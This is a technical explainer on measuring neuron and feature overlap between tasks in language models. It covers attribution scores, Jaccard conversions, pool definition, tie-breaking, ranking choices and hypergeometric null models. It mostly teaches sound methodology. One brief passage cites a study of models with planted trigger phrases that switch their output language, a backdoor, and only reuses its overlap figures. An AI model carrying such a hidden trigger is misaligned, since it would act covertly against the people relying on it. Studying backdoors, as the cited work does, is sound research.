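# Null models and selection thresholds for neuron and feature overlap between tasks

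## What an overlap score between two tasks measures

An overlap score measures how much two tasks depend on the same parts of a neural network. To compute one for a language model, a researcher estimates how much each part contributes to each task, keeps the highest-scoring parts for each, and counts how many appear on both lists. Researchers use these scores to support claims about how models organise their abilities. For example, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 tasks in six models and concluded that language and several kinds of reasoning run on largely separate neurons. Whether a score supports such a claim depends on what else could have produced it.

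### Neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's numbers separately. The MLP multiplies a token's list by a matrix to get a much longer list, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original length. A neuron is one entry in the longer list, and its activation is the value of that entry, after the nonlinear function, for a given token.

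The entries of the middle list are natural units to count because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, unlike the entries of the MLP's output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, needed about 100 times fewer units to account for a model's behaviour when they counted entries of the middle list instead of the output. Even the small models that Li and Subramani (2026) examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, with roughly two to four billion parameters, have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

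Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In one small language model, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron could be selected for both web programming and translation from Korean, although the two tasks have little in common. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so several must share a neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet established for large language models. Neurons can also become polysemantic in a model that has enough dimensions for all its concepts, if the directions that represent those concepts don't line up with individual neurons (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026).

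Overlap can also be counted in the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite the activations at one place in the model as a combination of a few vectors from a large dictionary. From an activation vector x, the SAE computes f = g(W(x − b) + c), where W is a learned matrix, b and c are learned offsets and g is a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Each entry of f is a feature, and the SAE rebuilds x from f. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and activity in f, so nearly all of f is zero on any one token. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* describes using an SAE to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, with separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

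Features have defects too. A concept can split across several features, and a specific feature can absorb cases that a more general one should cover, so two tasks that use the same concept may still have different features on their lists. Neurons are a better choice than their reputation suggests. With a suitable scoring method, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to account almost completely for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an account about as sparse as the one features gave. We use "unit" to mean either a neuron or a feature.

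### Scoring a unit

The direct way to find out whether a unit matters is activation patching. The researcher takes two versions of a prompt that call for different answers, runs the model on one of them while giving a single unit the activation it had on the other, and records how far the answer changes. That takes a separate run for every unit and every pair of prompts, which is out of the question for a million neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. As *AtP* (2024) explains, it needs two forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model, and one backward pass, which computes how sensitive the answer is to every activation. The score of a unit is

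attribution score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative prompt) × gradient of the answer score with respect to that activation.

Han and colleagues illustrate this with subject-verb agreement. "The keys on the table" takes "are", and "The key on the table" takes "is". The answer score can be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", where a logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token. Suppose a neuron has activation 2.0 on the plural prompt and 0.5 on the singular one, with a gradient of 0.4, meaning that the answer score rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation. Its attribution score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that reacts even more strongly to the plural but has a gradient of zero scores 0, because nothing later in the model uses its signal to determine the verb. A neuron with a steep gradient but the same activation on both prompts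 also scores 0. A neuron's score for the task is the sum of its scores over many such pairs.

The formula extrapolates the gradient in a straight line, but the model's response to a change in activation usually curves. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) defines the resulting error as the exact patching effect minus the estimate, and this error can be considerable. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimated and exact effects for connections between model components were weakly correlated (R² = 0.27) and that the estimates tended to be about twice the true size.

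Ablation checks the estimates by replacing the activations of chosen units and measuring how much worse the model does. The replacement can be zero, the unit's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on the alternative prompt. Ablation can test a whole list of units at once, including on a task other than the one that produced the list.

### From two lists to one number

The top-k set of a task consists of the k units with the highest attribution scores. Let X be the number of units that belong to the top-k sets of both tasks. The shared fraction is f = X/k. The Jaccard index divides X by the number of units that appear in at least one set. Since the two sets have 2k entries between them and the X common units appear twice, that number is 2k − X, and

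J = X / (2k − X).

Dividing top and bottom by k gives J = f / (2 − f), and solving for f gives

f = 2J / (1 + J).

Han and colleagues found an average Jaccard index of 12.9% between tasks from the same domain. This corresponds to a shared fraction of 0.258 / 1.129 = 22.9%, so two lists of 1,000 neurons each would have about 229 in common. The 3.0% they found between tasks from different domains corresponds to a shared fraction of 5.8%. For small values, the shared fraction is nearly twice the Jaccard index, so confusing the two causes an error of almost a factor of two.

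| Jaccard index | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 33.3% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fraction | 2.0% | 9.5% | 18.2% | 33.3% | 50% | 66.7% |

The conversion also recovers the number of shared items from a published index. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models with planted trigger phrases that make them switch to French or German, and compared the ten most important attention heads for each trigger. The Jaccard indices were 0.18, 0.33 and 0.43 in models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, which correspond to 3, 5 and 6 shared heads. The converted counts need rounding to the nearest whole number because the published indices are themselves rounded (0.33 gives 4.96).

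The formula for converting a Jaccard index into a shared fraction holds only for lists of equal length. A list of 100 units and a list of 1,000 cannot have a Jaccard index above 10%, even if the longer list contains all of the shorter one. The conversion is also nonlinear, so converting an average Jaccard index does not give the exact average shared fraction. It gives an upper limit, which is close to the true average when the individual Jaccard values are close together.

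### What can make a score high

The explanation that researchers usually hope for is that both tasks use the same computation. At least four others lead to the same number.

Longer lists overlap more by chance. If each list holds a quarter of all selectable units, two random lists share 25% of their entries on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about 14.3%. If each holds a thousandth, they share 0.1% on average. Lengthening the lists can therefore raise a score even when the tasks stay the same. Han and colleagues measured a Jaccard index between domains of 3.0% when they took the top 0.1% of neurons and 10.2% when they took the top 5%.

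Some units are selected for every task, and overlap among them is weak evidence of what two particular tasks have in common. Li and Subramani selected attention heads and whole MLP blocks for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 of these components were selected for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token, which every prompt contains. Across their models, removing the components selected for a different task hurt accuracy on a task about as much as removing the components selected for that task.

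Two tasks may have a high overlap score because their prompts share a format or vocabulary. Using pairs of prompts removes part of this problem, since a unit that responds only to the layout has the same activation on both versions and scores zero. But a unit that helps express the answer in a form both tasks share, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, can still score high on both. When Li and Subramani repeated their comparison with neurons, overlap was near zero for almost every pair of tasks. The exception was ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. These tasks may share a way of reasoning, but they also share school-science vocabulary and a question format, and the overlap score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

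Finally, the two sets of attribution scores can contain the same errors. If the straight-line estimate exaggerates a unit's effect on one task, it may well do the same on the other, and the unit then reaches both lists when it shouldn't. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found such errors in GPT-2, where four components accounted for 80% of the total error and each component's errors were consistently in one direction. Li and Subramani found that two scoring methods applied to the same task chose components with a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave 0.56. Part of the apparent overlap between the tasks may therefore have come from the method.

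### How real sharing goes missing

Errors that differ between the two lists have the opposite effect. Suppose two tasks use exactly the same 1,000 units, and each task's list has 1,000 places. Because the scores are noisy, each list includes only half of the true units, independently of the other list, and fills its remaining places at random from a very large pool. Each true unit then has a one in four chance of being on both lists, so the lists share about 250 units and the Jaccard index is about 14.3%, even though the tasks use identical units. Two random lists that each hold a quarter of the pool would have about the same index.

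Noise on this scale is realistic. Li and Subramani made a separate list of neurons for each example of a task. The neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up a median of only 3.9% of an example's list. Pooling the examples steadies the selection, but it does not guarantee agreement between two versions of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied the complexity, syntax or subject of a task's prompts and compared the top 5% of connections between components. The average Jaccard index between variants of one task ranged from 0.30 to 0.66 across tasks and models, which means that two variants shared very roughly 46% to 80% of each list. The models may handle the variants differently, or the selection may be unstable. Either way, we shouldn't expect two distinct tasks to come near 100%, and a low score between them is weak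 evidence that they use separate computations.

### Null models, p-values and effect sizes

A Jaccard index of 14.3% can come from tasks that share everything or from lists that overlap only by chance. Whether it is high or low depends on the value expected without the sharing in question. A null model is a stated procedure for producing that value. The simplest null model draws both lists at random from the same pool, and its average overlap is the chance baseline. Stricter null models preserve some property of the selected units, such as the layers they come from or how often they are active.

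A p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a score at least as high as the observed one. It does not measure the probability that the tasks share a computation, or how much they share. An effect size, such as the shared fraction minus its chance baseline, measures how much they share. For example, two random lists of 1,000 units from a pool of one million have one unit in common on average. Ten common units would have a p-value of about one in ten million, even though 99% of each list would be missing from the other.

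A tiny p-value rules out only the null model used to calculate it. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared the ten most important attention heads in language models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Pairs of random ten-head lists had a Jaccard index of about 0.05 at the 95th percentile, which is one head in common, and the p-values of the observed overlaps were at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. These results rule out chance overlap, but not the possibility that some heads would make the list for any prompt, because the random lists don't favour any head.

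*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues generally for more demanding comparisons. Its title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found that a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people. Correcting for the number of tests removes simple false findings like this one. It is harder to deal with effects that look large compared with chance but unremarkable compared with the same network with random weights.

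To interpret an overlap score, the researcher first fixes the pool of units and the rule for selecting them, then calculates how many units random lists from that pool would share. The next step is to correct for units that almost any task selects. The researcher then runs control comparisons, using the overlap with unrelated tasks as a floor and the overlap of a task with itself on fresh examples as a ceiling. After that, a permutation test recomputes the score with shuffled labels, and the choice of what to shuffle depends on the claim. Finally, the researcher justifies the cutoff and reports the overlap at several others. The same steps also work for checking a published result, such as that of Han and colleagues, and the limits of what overlap can establish are easiest to judge afterward.

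## Fixing the pool of units and the selection rule

Two researchers can compare the same two tasks in the same model and report very different overlap scores if they select from different pools of units or rank the units differently. These choices also change how much overlap unrelated tasks would show, so a researcher should fix both before calculating any overlap.

### Which units belong in the pool

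The pool consists of all units that could have been selected, and N is its size. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers of 9,216 neurons each, so N = 239,616 when neurons are selected from all layers together. For SAE features, the dictionary size is only an upper limit on N, because dictionaries often contain dead features, which are not active on any input and so cannot be on a list of active features.

Leaving dead features in the pool makes chance overlap look far smaller than it is. In *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, Wu and Zhu (2026) studied two models that process images and text and exchange messages as arrays of numbers. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on these messages, but only 50 of the features ever fired. They then collected the features that were active on each of nine benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, medicine and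 programming, and found an average Jaccard index of 0.906 between benchmarks.

If one benchmark uses 47 features and another uses 48, two random sets of these sizes from a pool of 4,096 would share about half a feature on average (the product of the set sizes divided by the pool size), for a Jaccard index of about 0.006. The observed 0.906 would be about 150 times this chance baseline. From a pool of 50, random sets of the same sizes would share about 45 features on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.905. They must share at least 45, because their sizes add up to 95 and the pool has only 50 features.

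The sizes 47 and 48 are a guess, however, because Wu and Zhu don't report how many features each benchmark uses. The Jaccard index of two sets drawn from 50 features is a fraction with a denominator of at most 50, but ten of the 36 published values don't match any such fraction after rounding. For example, the value for GSM8K and HumanEval+ is 0.922, which matches 47/51 but no fraction with a smaller denominator. The ten values may be averages of several smaller comparisons, or they may come from a run with more active features. The match with 0.905 shows that 0.906 is weak evidence of shared content, but it doesn't prove that the overlap is due to chance, because nobody can calculate the right baseline without the actual set sizes. Wu and Zhu warn that the small number of active features may inflate the index, and they call for comparisons with sets of matching size.

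They also varied the size of the dictionary, and 50 features were active whether it had 128 features or 4,096. A baseline calculated from the whole dictionary would have made the same overlap look about 32 times more surprising in the larger SAE, just because it had more dead features.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses a better definition of the pool, which is the set of features active at the relevant positions in a fixed set of prompts, counted before any ranking or attribution. For an overlap between two tasks, the pool can be the features active on either task's prompts. The researcher should also report how many are active on both, because a feature that never fires on one of the tasks cannot be shared.

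### Ties at zero

Attribution scores can shrink the pool further, because a feature with the same activation on both prompts of a pair scores exactly zero. If fewer than k features have a non-zero score, the sorting routine fills the rest of the list with features tied at zero.

Suppose an SAE has 16,000 features and each task's list contains the 100 with the highest scores. Each task has 60 features with non-zero scores, and the two tasks have none of these in common. The other 40 places in each list go to features that scored zero. Many sorting routines keep tied entries in their original order, so both lists receive the zero-scored features with the lowest index numbers, which will usually be the same ones. The shared fraction is then 40% and the Jaccard index is 40/160 = 25%, although no feature matters for both tasks. If the researcher breaks ties at random instead, the lists share about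 0.4 features on average.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that the way ties are broken can inflate the overlap between sets of attention heads. They trained several versions of a small transformer to predict the next step of a formal proof, some with most weights fixed at zero. The ten highest-ranked heads in different versions overlapped strongly when they broke ties in a fixed order, but far less when they broke ties at random. Much of the apparent agreement had come from the order in which the software stored the heads.

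To avoid this, the researcher counts the non-zero scores for each task and keeps k below the smaller count. Li and Subramani faced the problem when they applied their method to SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. Their SAEs had 425,984 features in total, but only about 10,700 to 31,100 had a non-zero score on any one example. Selecting 10% of all features would have required about 42,600, more than had non-zero scores, so they took the top 10% of the features with non-zero scores instead.

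### Unequal amounts of data

Some studies put a unit on a task's list if it is active on at least one example, so the list grows as the researcher adds examples. A feature that fires on 1% of examples has a 9.6% chance of making the list with 10 examples, a 63% chance with 100 and a 99% chance with 500. If every feature in a large pool fires independently at this rate on two tasks, adding examples alone raises the Jaccard index between the tasks from about 5% to 46% and then to 99%.

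In *A Discrete Generative Model of Neuronal Spiking Activity on Microelectrode Arrays*, Tanveer, Mostajo-Radji and Wang (2026) measured this effect in 31 recordings of biological neurons. Of these, 18 came from brain organoids, which are small pieces of lab-grown human brain tissue, and 13 came from slices of human hippocampus. The researchers used a neural network to describe each recording with a shared vocabulary of 961 short activity patterns, then compared which patterns occurred in which recordings. Each recording contained between 117 and 1,756 pattern occurrences, and raw overlap had a correlation of 0.96 with this number.

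When Tanveer and colleagues drew the same number of token occurrences from every recording, hippocampal slices resembled each other more than organoids did, with average overlaps of 0.1232 and 0.1095. This order held for every sample size from 40 to 117, the largest number that all recordings could supply. The raw data had given the opposite order, with average overlaps of 0.221 for slices and 0.394 for organoids. They also left out a special token that stands for an empty patch of the recording. It made up 91.7% of all tokens and occurred in every recording, and including it would have pushed the overlap close to 1.

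Wu and Zhu's indices also came from unequal amounts of data, with 1,800 messages for GSM8K but only 90 for AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. The eight lowest indices all involve AIME 2024. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, because AIME 2025 also had 90 messages and its indices with the larger benchmarks were between 0.901 and 0.912.

Fixed-length lists don't grow with the data, but unequal sample sizes still distort them. Scores averaged over fewer examples are noisier, so more of the wrong units make the list, which usually lowers the overlap. Using the same number of examples for every task removes this distortion.

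### Ranking by activation, contrast or attribution

Three common rankings can each put a different unit at the top, as in this invented example:

| Unit | Activation on the original prompt | Activation on the alternative prompt | Gradient | Contrast | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Unit A has the highest activation, but it may be just as active on any other text. Ranking by activation selects many units like it, which raises the overlap between any two tasks. Ranking by contrast, the difference in activation between two conditions, favours unit B, which distinguishes the two prompts even though the model doesn't use the distinction for its answer. Only ranking by attribution puts unit C first.

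In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) selected units with a method that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain. They gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words and recorded the output of every layer, treating each entry of these outputs as a unit. They ranked the units by t-value, which is the average difference between the two conditions divided by its standard error, so a small but reliable difference can outrank a large, erratic one. Ablating the top 0.125% of units clearly damaged performance on language tests, while ablating equally many random units had little effect.

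The specificity of a contrast depends on its control condition. Sentences differ from made-up words in grammar, meaning and word familiarity, so the list may include units that respond to any of these. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used similar contrasts for reasoning and for understanding other people's thoughts, they found specialised units in only some of the models. Han and colleagues cite these mixed results. Their method combines a contrast with attribution and uses paired prompts to give each task a closely matched control.

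### Signed or absolute scores

A positive attribution score means that a unit helps the model reach the correct answer, and a negative score means that it hinders it. Ranking by absolute value ignores the sign, so a neuron that supports the correct answer in one task and works against it in another counts as shared. That is reasonable for a claim that both tasks involve the neuron, but not for a claim that both rely on it. To distinguish these cases, researchers can also report how many shared units have the same sign in both tasks.

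The ranking of units also depends on whether the researcher takes absolute values before or after averaging over examples. Suppose unit A scores +1 on half of the examples and −1 on the other half, while unit B scores +0.3 on all of them. Taking absolute values first gives averages of 1 for A and 0.3 for B, so A ranks higher. Averaging first gives 0 for A and 0.3 for B, so B ranks higher.

Scores do change sign in practice. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored the connections between model components on ten samples of the same task. In GPT-2, 9.1% of connections changed sign between samples, and in Qwen 2.5, on a different task, 6.5% did. They proposed using bootstrapping to keep only connections with a consistent sign. This means drawing many new samples from the existing examples, with repetition, and recalculating the scores for each. A connection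 is kept if a confidence interval around its average score lies on one side of a threshold.

In this filter, Nikankin and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the bootstrap scores by the square root of the number of bootstrap samples. That standard deviation already estimates the uncertainty of the average score, so anyone who copies the filter should leave out the division. With their ten samples, dividing makes the interval about three times too narrow, so unstable connections can pass.

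Sign conventions also differ. One of the formulas that Li and Subramani use puts the activation on the alternative prompt first in the subtraction, so helpful units get negative scores. A researcher who wants to keep only helpful units has to check which convention the software uses.

### One ranking per layer or one for the whole model

A researcher can rank all units together or select the same number from each layer. Suppose a model has 20 layers of 10,000 neurons, and the researcher selects 2,000 neurons for each task. If each layer supplies 100, two random lists share one neuron per layer on average, or 20 in total, which is 1% of a list. If the researcher instead ranks all neurons together, the highest scores for both tasks might fall in the same four layers, with 500 neurons from each. Even if the neurons are chosen at random within those layers, the lists share 25 per layer on average,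 or 100 in total, which is 5%. The higher overlap arises because both lists draw on the same layers, so it is not evidence that the tasks use the same neurons.

Selecting per layer prevents this, but it also takes 100 neurons from any layer that contributes nothing to the task, where even the highest scores are negligible. Ranking units across the whole model better shows where the important ones are, provided that the baseline takes the layers into account.

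A random baseline must draw from the same pool of units as the selection rule. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), Fan, Dalvi and colleagues selected the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons from individual layers of the language model BERT, which have 768 neurons each. Random lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.021, about the value expected from a pool of 768. A baseline drawn from all 12 layers together would have been about 13 times lower.

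### Summing scores or requiring recurrence

The scores from single examples have to be combined into one list per task. Summing them favours units with large effects, even if those effects occur in only a few examples. The alternative is to make a list for each example and keep the units that appear on many lists.

A strict recurrence rule can leave very few units. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) kept SAE features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, with similar requirements for different groups of prompts. This left between 4 and 78 features, depending on the task and the type of SAE.

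Recurrence also depends on the mix of prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different sentence templates for the same task activate different parts of a model, so it analysed the templates separately. If a task's prompts are split evenly between two templates, a unit that matters on every prompt of only one template recurs on 50% of examples. A rule requiring recurrence on 90% of examples excludes that unit, but a rule based on scores summed across examples may well include it.

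The recurring units also do not always produce the answer. Li and Subramani studied a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. In Gemma 2 2B, 256 SAE features were among the top features for at least half of the examples, but removing them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features made the correct name far less probable. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary from example to example. An overlap score based on recurring features would therefore have compared the templates, not the features that select the name.

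### How the size of the unit changes the result

Li and Subramani compared neurons with larger units, which they call components, on the same six tasks and five models. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and each had between 234 and 1,188 components and more than 200,000 neurons. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the task with the two names, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the science questions of ARC Easy and ARC Challenge.

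To build each task's set, they listed the top K% of units by attribution score for each of 1,000 examples, then kept the units that appeared on at least P% of the lists. Their main results use K = 10 and P = 50, and they repeated the analysis for K from 1 to 30 and P up to 100.

They scored the units with two methods. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) multiplies the difference in activation by the average of gradients calculated at several points between the two prompts. This reduces the error from extrapolating a single gradient. RelP (relevance patching) replaces the gradient with a signal from a modified backward pass.

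| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's list that belongs to the task's set | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean Jaccard index between tasks | 0.56 | about 0.38 | at most 0.12 in any model | at most 0.12 in any model |
| Extra accuracy lost compared with removing random units, as a share of normal accuracy | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
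| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The table's third row comes from an ablation test on 200 new examples per task. Li and Subramani set the activations of a task's units to zero and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a random set of units. The random set contained the same numbers of attention heads and MLP blocks and none of the task's own units. This control is necessary because removing enough units of any kind will damage a model.

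The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own set is removed, minus the average loss when the sets of the other five tasks are removed. A gap near zero means the other tasks' sets do about as much damage on average as the task's own. When Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages instead of with zero, the gaps under EAP-IG rose to 1.6 points for components and 36.1 points for neurons. The name task was an exception among the neuron results because removing its set did not change its accuracy.

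Much of the overlap between component sets follows from the size of the units. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B combines the effects of 9,216 neurons, so it tends to outrank an attention head on any task. The model has 234 components, and K = 10% gives each example a list of 24. On average, MLP blocks filled between 20 and 23.7 of those places, although the model has only 26 such blocks. Two lists of 24 containing only MLP blocks would have to share at least 22 of them, giving a Jaccard index of at least 0.85. The actual indices between tasks in the two Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. As with Wu and Zhu's 50 active features, the effective pool is much smaller than the full one. The specificity gap adds little independent evidence here, because removing two nearly identical sets will necessarily do nearly identical damage.

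At the level of neurons, large differences in set size instead lower the Jaccard index. The recurrence rule allows these differences because it does not fix the number of units. In Gemma 2 2B under EAP-IG, the set for ARC Challenge has about 173 neurons and the set for the colour questions about 6,870. Even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one, their Jaccard index would be only 2.5%.

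The set for ARC Easy has about 460 neurons and the set for ARC Challenge has 173, so the index between the two can't exceed 0.38. Across models, Li and Subramani found values from 0.35 to 0.56 for this pair. A value of 0.35 in Gemma 2 2B would mean that about 164 of ARC Challenge's 173 neurons also belong to the set for ARC Easy. An index that suggests moderate overlap can therefore occur when one set lies almost entirely inside the other. For addition, the low index does reflect a lack of sharing, since its set of about 850 neurons has only 25 in common with another task's set on average. When set sizes differ, researchers should report them, along with the share of the smaller set that belongs to the larger one.

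SAE features gave results close to those for neurons. Li and Subramani tested them only in Gemma 2 2B, where EAP-IG and RelP largely agreed. Under EAP-IG, an average of 17.3% of an example's list belonged to the task's set, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model. Most of the difference came from addition, where the share was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Features allowed much smaller sets, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. SAEs with four times as many features did not make the lists more consistent.

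The pool also excluded the part of the activations that the SAEs did not capture, which was between 6% and 53% of the variance, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani kept this part unchanged when they removed features, so anything two tasks shared there could not appear in the overlap or ablation results.

### When attribution methods disagree

In Li and Subramani's study, the sets of components that EAP-IG and RelP selected for the same task overlapped less (a Jaccard index of 0.23) than the sets that EAP-IG selected for two different tasks (0.56). A likely reason is that MLP blocks made up over 90% of EAP-IG's sets in the Gemma models, while RelP selected many more attention heads.

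This reversal occurs only for components. For neurons, the two methods had an index of 0.16 on the same task, somewhat above the average between different tasks. The agreement is still poor, though part of the shortfall may again come from unequal set sizes.

Other studies found similar disagreement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared the connections selected by EAP-IG with those selected by ACDC, a slower method that tests connections by intervening on them. On one task, the Jaccard index between the two selections was 0.598 in a model with 70 million parameters and 0.281 in a model with 1.4 billion. Fan and colleagues compared six ways of ranking neurons for grammatical categories such as nouns and verbs. Each method's average index with the others ranged from 0.09 to 0.27, which is well above the 0.021 for random lists but still low.

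Settings within a single method can matter as much. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) applied EAP-IG to a Llama model on a number-comparison task. Combining scores by median instead of sum, while also changing the type of replacement activation, produced a set with a Jaccard index of just 0.086 with the typical set from other settings.

Both tasks in a comparison therefore need the same method with the same settings, or differences between methods will look like differences between tasks. Even then, the method's bias toward certain units can put the same units on both lists. Repeating the whole comparison with a second method shows which conclusions depend on the choice of method. In Li and Subramani's study, the contrast between components and neurons held under both methods, but the amount of overlap between component sets varied. At P = 100%, it fell almost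 to zero under RelP while remaining substantial under EAP-IG.

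## Computing the overlap expected from random sets

The simplest null model takes the pool and the list lengths as fixed and fills both lists by drawing units at random. It assumes that every unit in the pool is equally likely to be selected and that selection for one task doesn't affect selection for the other. Real models violate the first assumption badly. The random draw is still the place to start, because its results are exact and take seconds to compute, and an overlap no larger than expected by chance needs no further explanation.

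### The distribution of the shared count

Suppose the pool contains N units, one list holds a of them and the other holds b. Keep the first list as it is and draw the second at random. There are C(N, b) possible second lists, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. To share exactly x units with the first list, the second must take x of the a units on it and the other b − x from the N − a units outside it. The number of shared units X therefore has the distribution

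P(X = x) = C(a, x) · C(N − a, b − x) / C(N, b),

which statisticians call the hypergeometric distribution.

A small case is easy to check by hand. If each list contains three units from a pool of ten, there are 120 possible second lists. Of these, 35 share nothing with the first list, 63 share one unit, 21 share two and one shares all three. The average is 0.9 shared units, and the chance of sharing at least two is 22/120, or about 18%.

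The average follows without any counting. Each of the b units on the second list has a probability of a/N of also being on the first, so

expected number shared = ab/N, or k²/N when both lists have k units.

Two lists of 200 and 1,000 units drawn at random from a pool of 10,000 share 20 units on average. If both lists have k units and the pool has N, they share k²/N units on average. The expected shared fraction of each list is therefore k/N, the same as the fraction of the pool that each list contains.

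The variance is

Var(X) = b · (a/N) · (1 − a/N) · (N − b)/(N − 1).

Without the last factor, this is the variance for b independent draws. That factor reduces the variance because each draw removes a unit from the pool. For two lists of k units, the formula becomes k²(N − k)² / (N²(N − 1)). If the lists are short compared with the pool, the variance is close to the expected count, so the standard deviation is roughly the square root of that count.

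The p-value of an observed overlap x is the upper-tail probability P(X ≥ x), the sum of P(X = i) from i = x up to the length of the shorter list. Standard software computes it exactly. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) uses this test to check whether the top neurons for a concept in speech and in text overlap more than random sets would.

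Converting the overlap to a z-score (its distance from the mean in standard deviations) and finding the p-value from a normal distribution is less reliable than calculating the p-value exactly. Two random lists of 50 from a pool of 768 share 3.26 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1.69. Ten shared units are 4.0 standard deviations above the mean, for which the normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.00003. The exact p-value is 0.0008, about 24 times larger, because the overlap's distribution has a longer upper tail than the normal curve.

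If the list lengths are fixed, the Jaccard index rises whenever the number of shared units rises, so both have the same p-value and the index needs no separate test. When the lengths also vary by chance, as in ecological records of which species occur at which sites, there are dedicated tests such as those in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*.

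### The expected Jaccard index

Let p = k/N be the share of the pool that each list holds. A given unit is on both random lists with probability p², and on at least one with probability 2p − p². Dividing the first by the second gives

expected Jaccard index ≈ p / (2 − p).

If the lists hold different shares p and q, the approximation is pq / (p + q − pq).

| Share of the pool on each list | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
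|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shared fraction | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Expected Jaccard index | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 14.3% | 25% | 33.3% |

This is an approximation because it divides one average by another, while the expected index is the average of a ratio. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* gives the exact value, which multiplies each possible index x/(2k − x) by its probability P(X = x) and adds up the results. The exact value is always a little higher, but the gap rarely matters. For 50 units from 768, the exact value is 0.0340 and the approximation is 0.0337. The gap is larger for very short lists, such as ten attention heads from 272, where the exact value is 0.0197 and the approximation is 0.0187. The expected index can also be estimated by simulation, as *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment* does with 100,000 random draws.

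The formula for P(X = x) in *Language Triggers* has a misprint in its denominator, but the paper's formulas for the expected index and the p-value are correct. The paper also rounds down when it converts an index into a number of shared heads, so an index of 0.33 for two lists of ten heads gives four shared heads instead of five.

### Three or more lists

If three lists of k units are drawn independently at random from N units, each unit is on all three with probability (k/N)³. The expected number of units on all three is therefore N · (k/N)³ = k³/N². For m lists, the expected number is kᵐ/Nᵐ⁻¹.

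Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, reached the same averages by a longer method. They studied multilingual BERT (m-BERT), a version of the language model BERT trained on many languages. At each layer, m-BERT represents each word by 768 numbers. Antverg and Belinkov ranked these numbers by how informative each was about a grammatical attribute, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, and compared the top 100.

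Their formula counts the ways in which i rankings can each select m units out of n with exactly k units common to all of them:

C_i[n, m, k] = C(n, k) · ( C(n − k, m − k)^i − Σ_j C_i[n − k, m − k, j] ), with j running from 1 to m − k.

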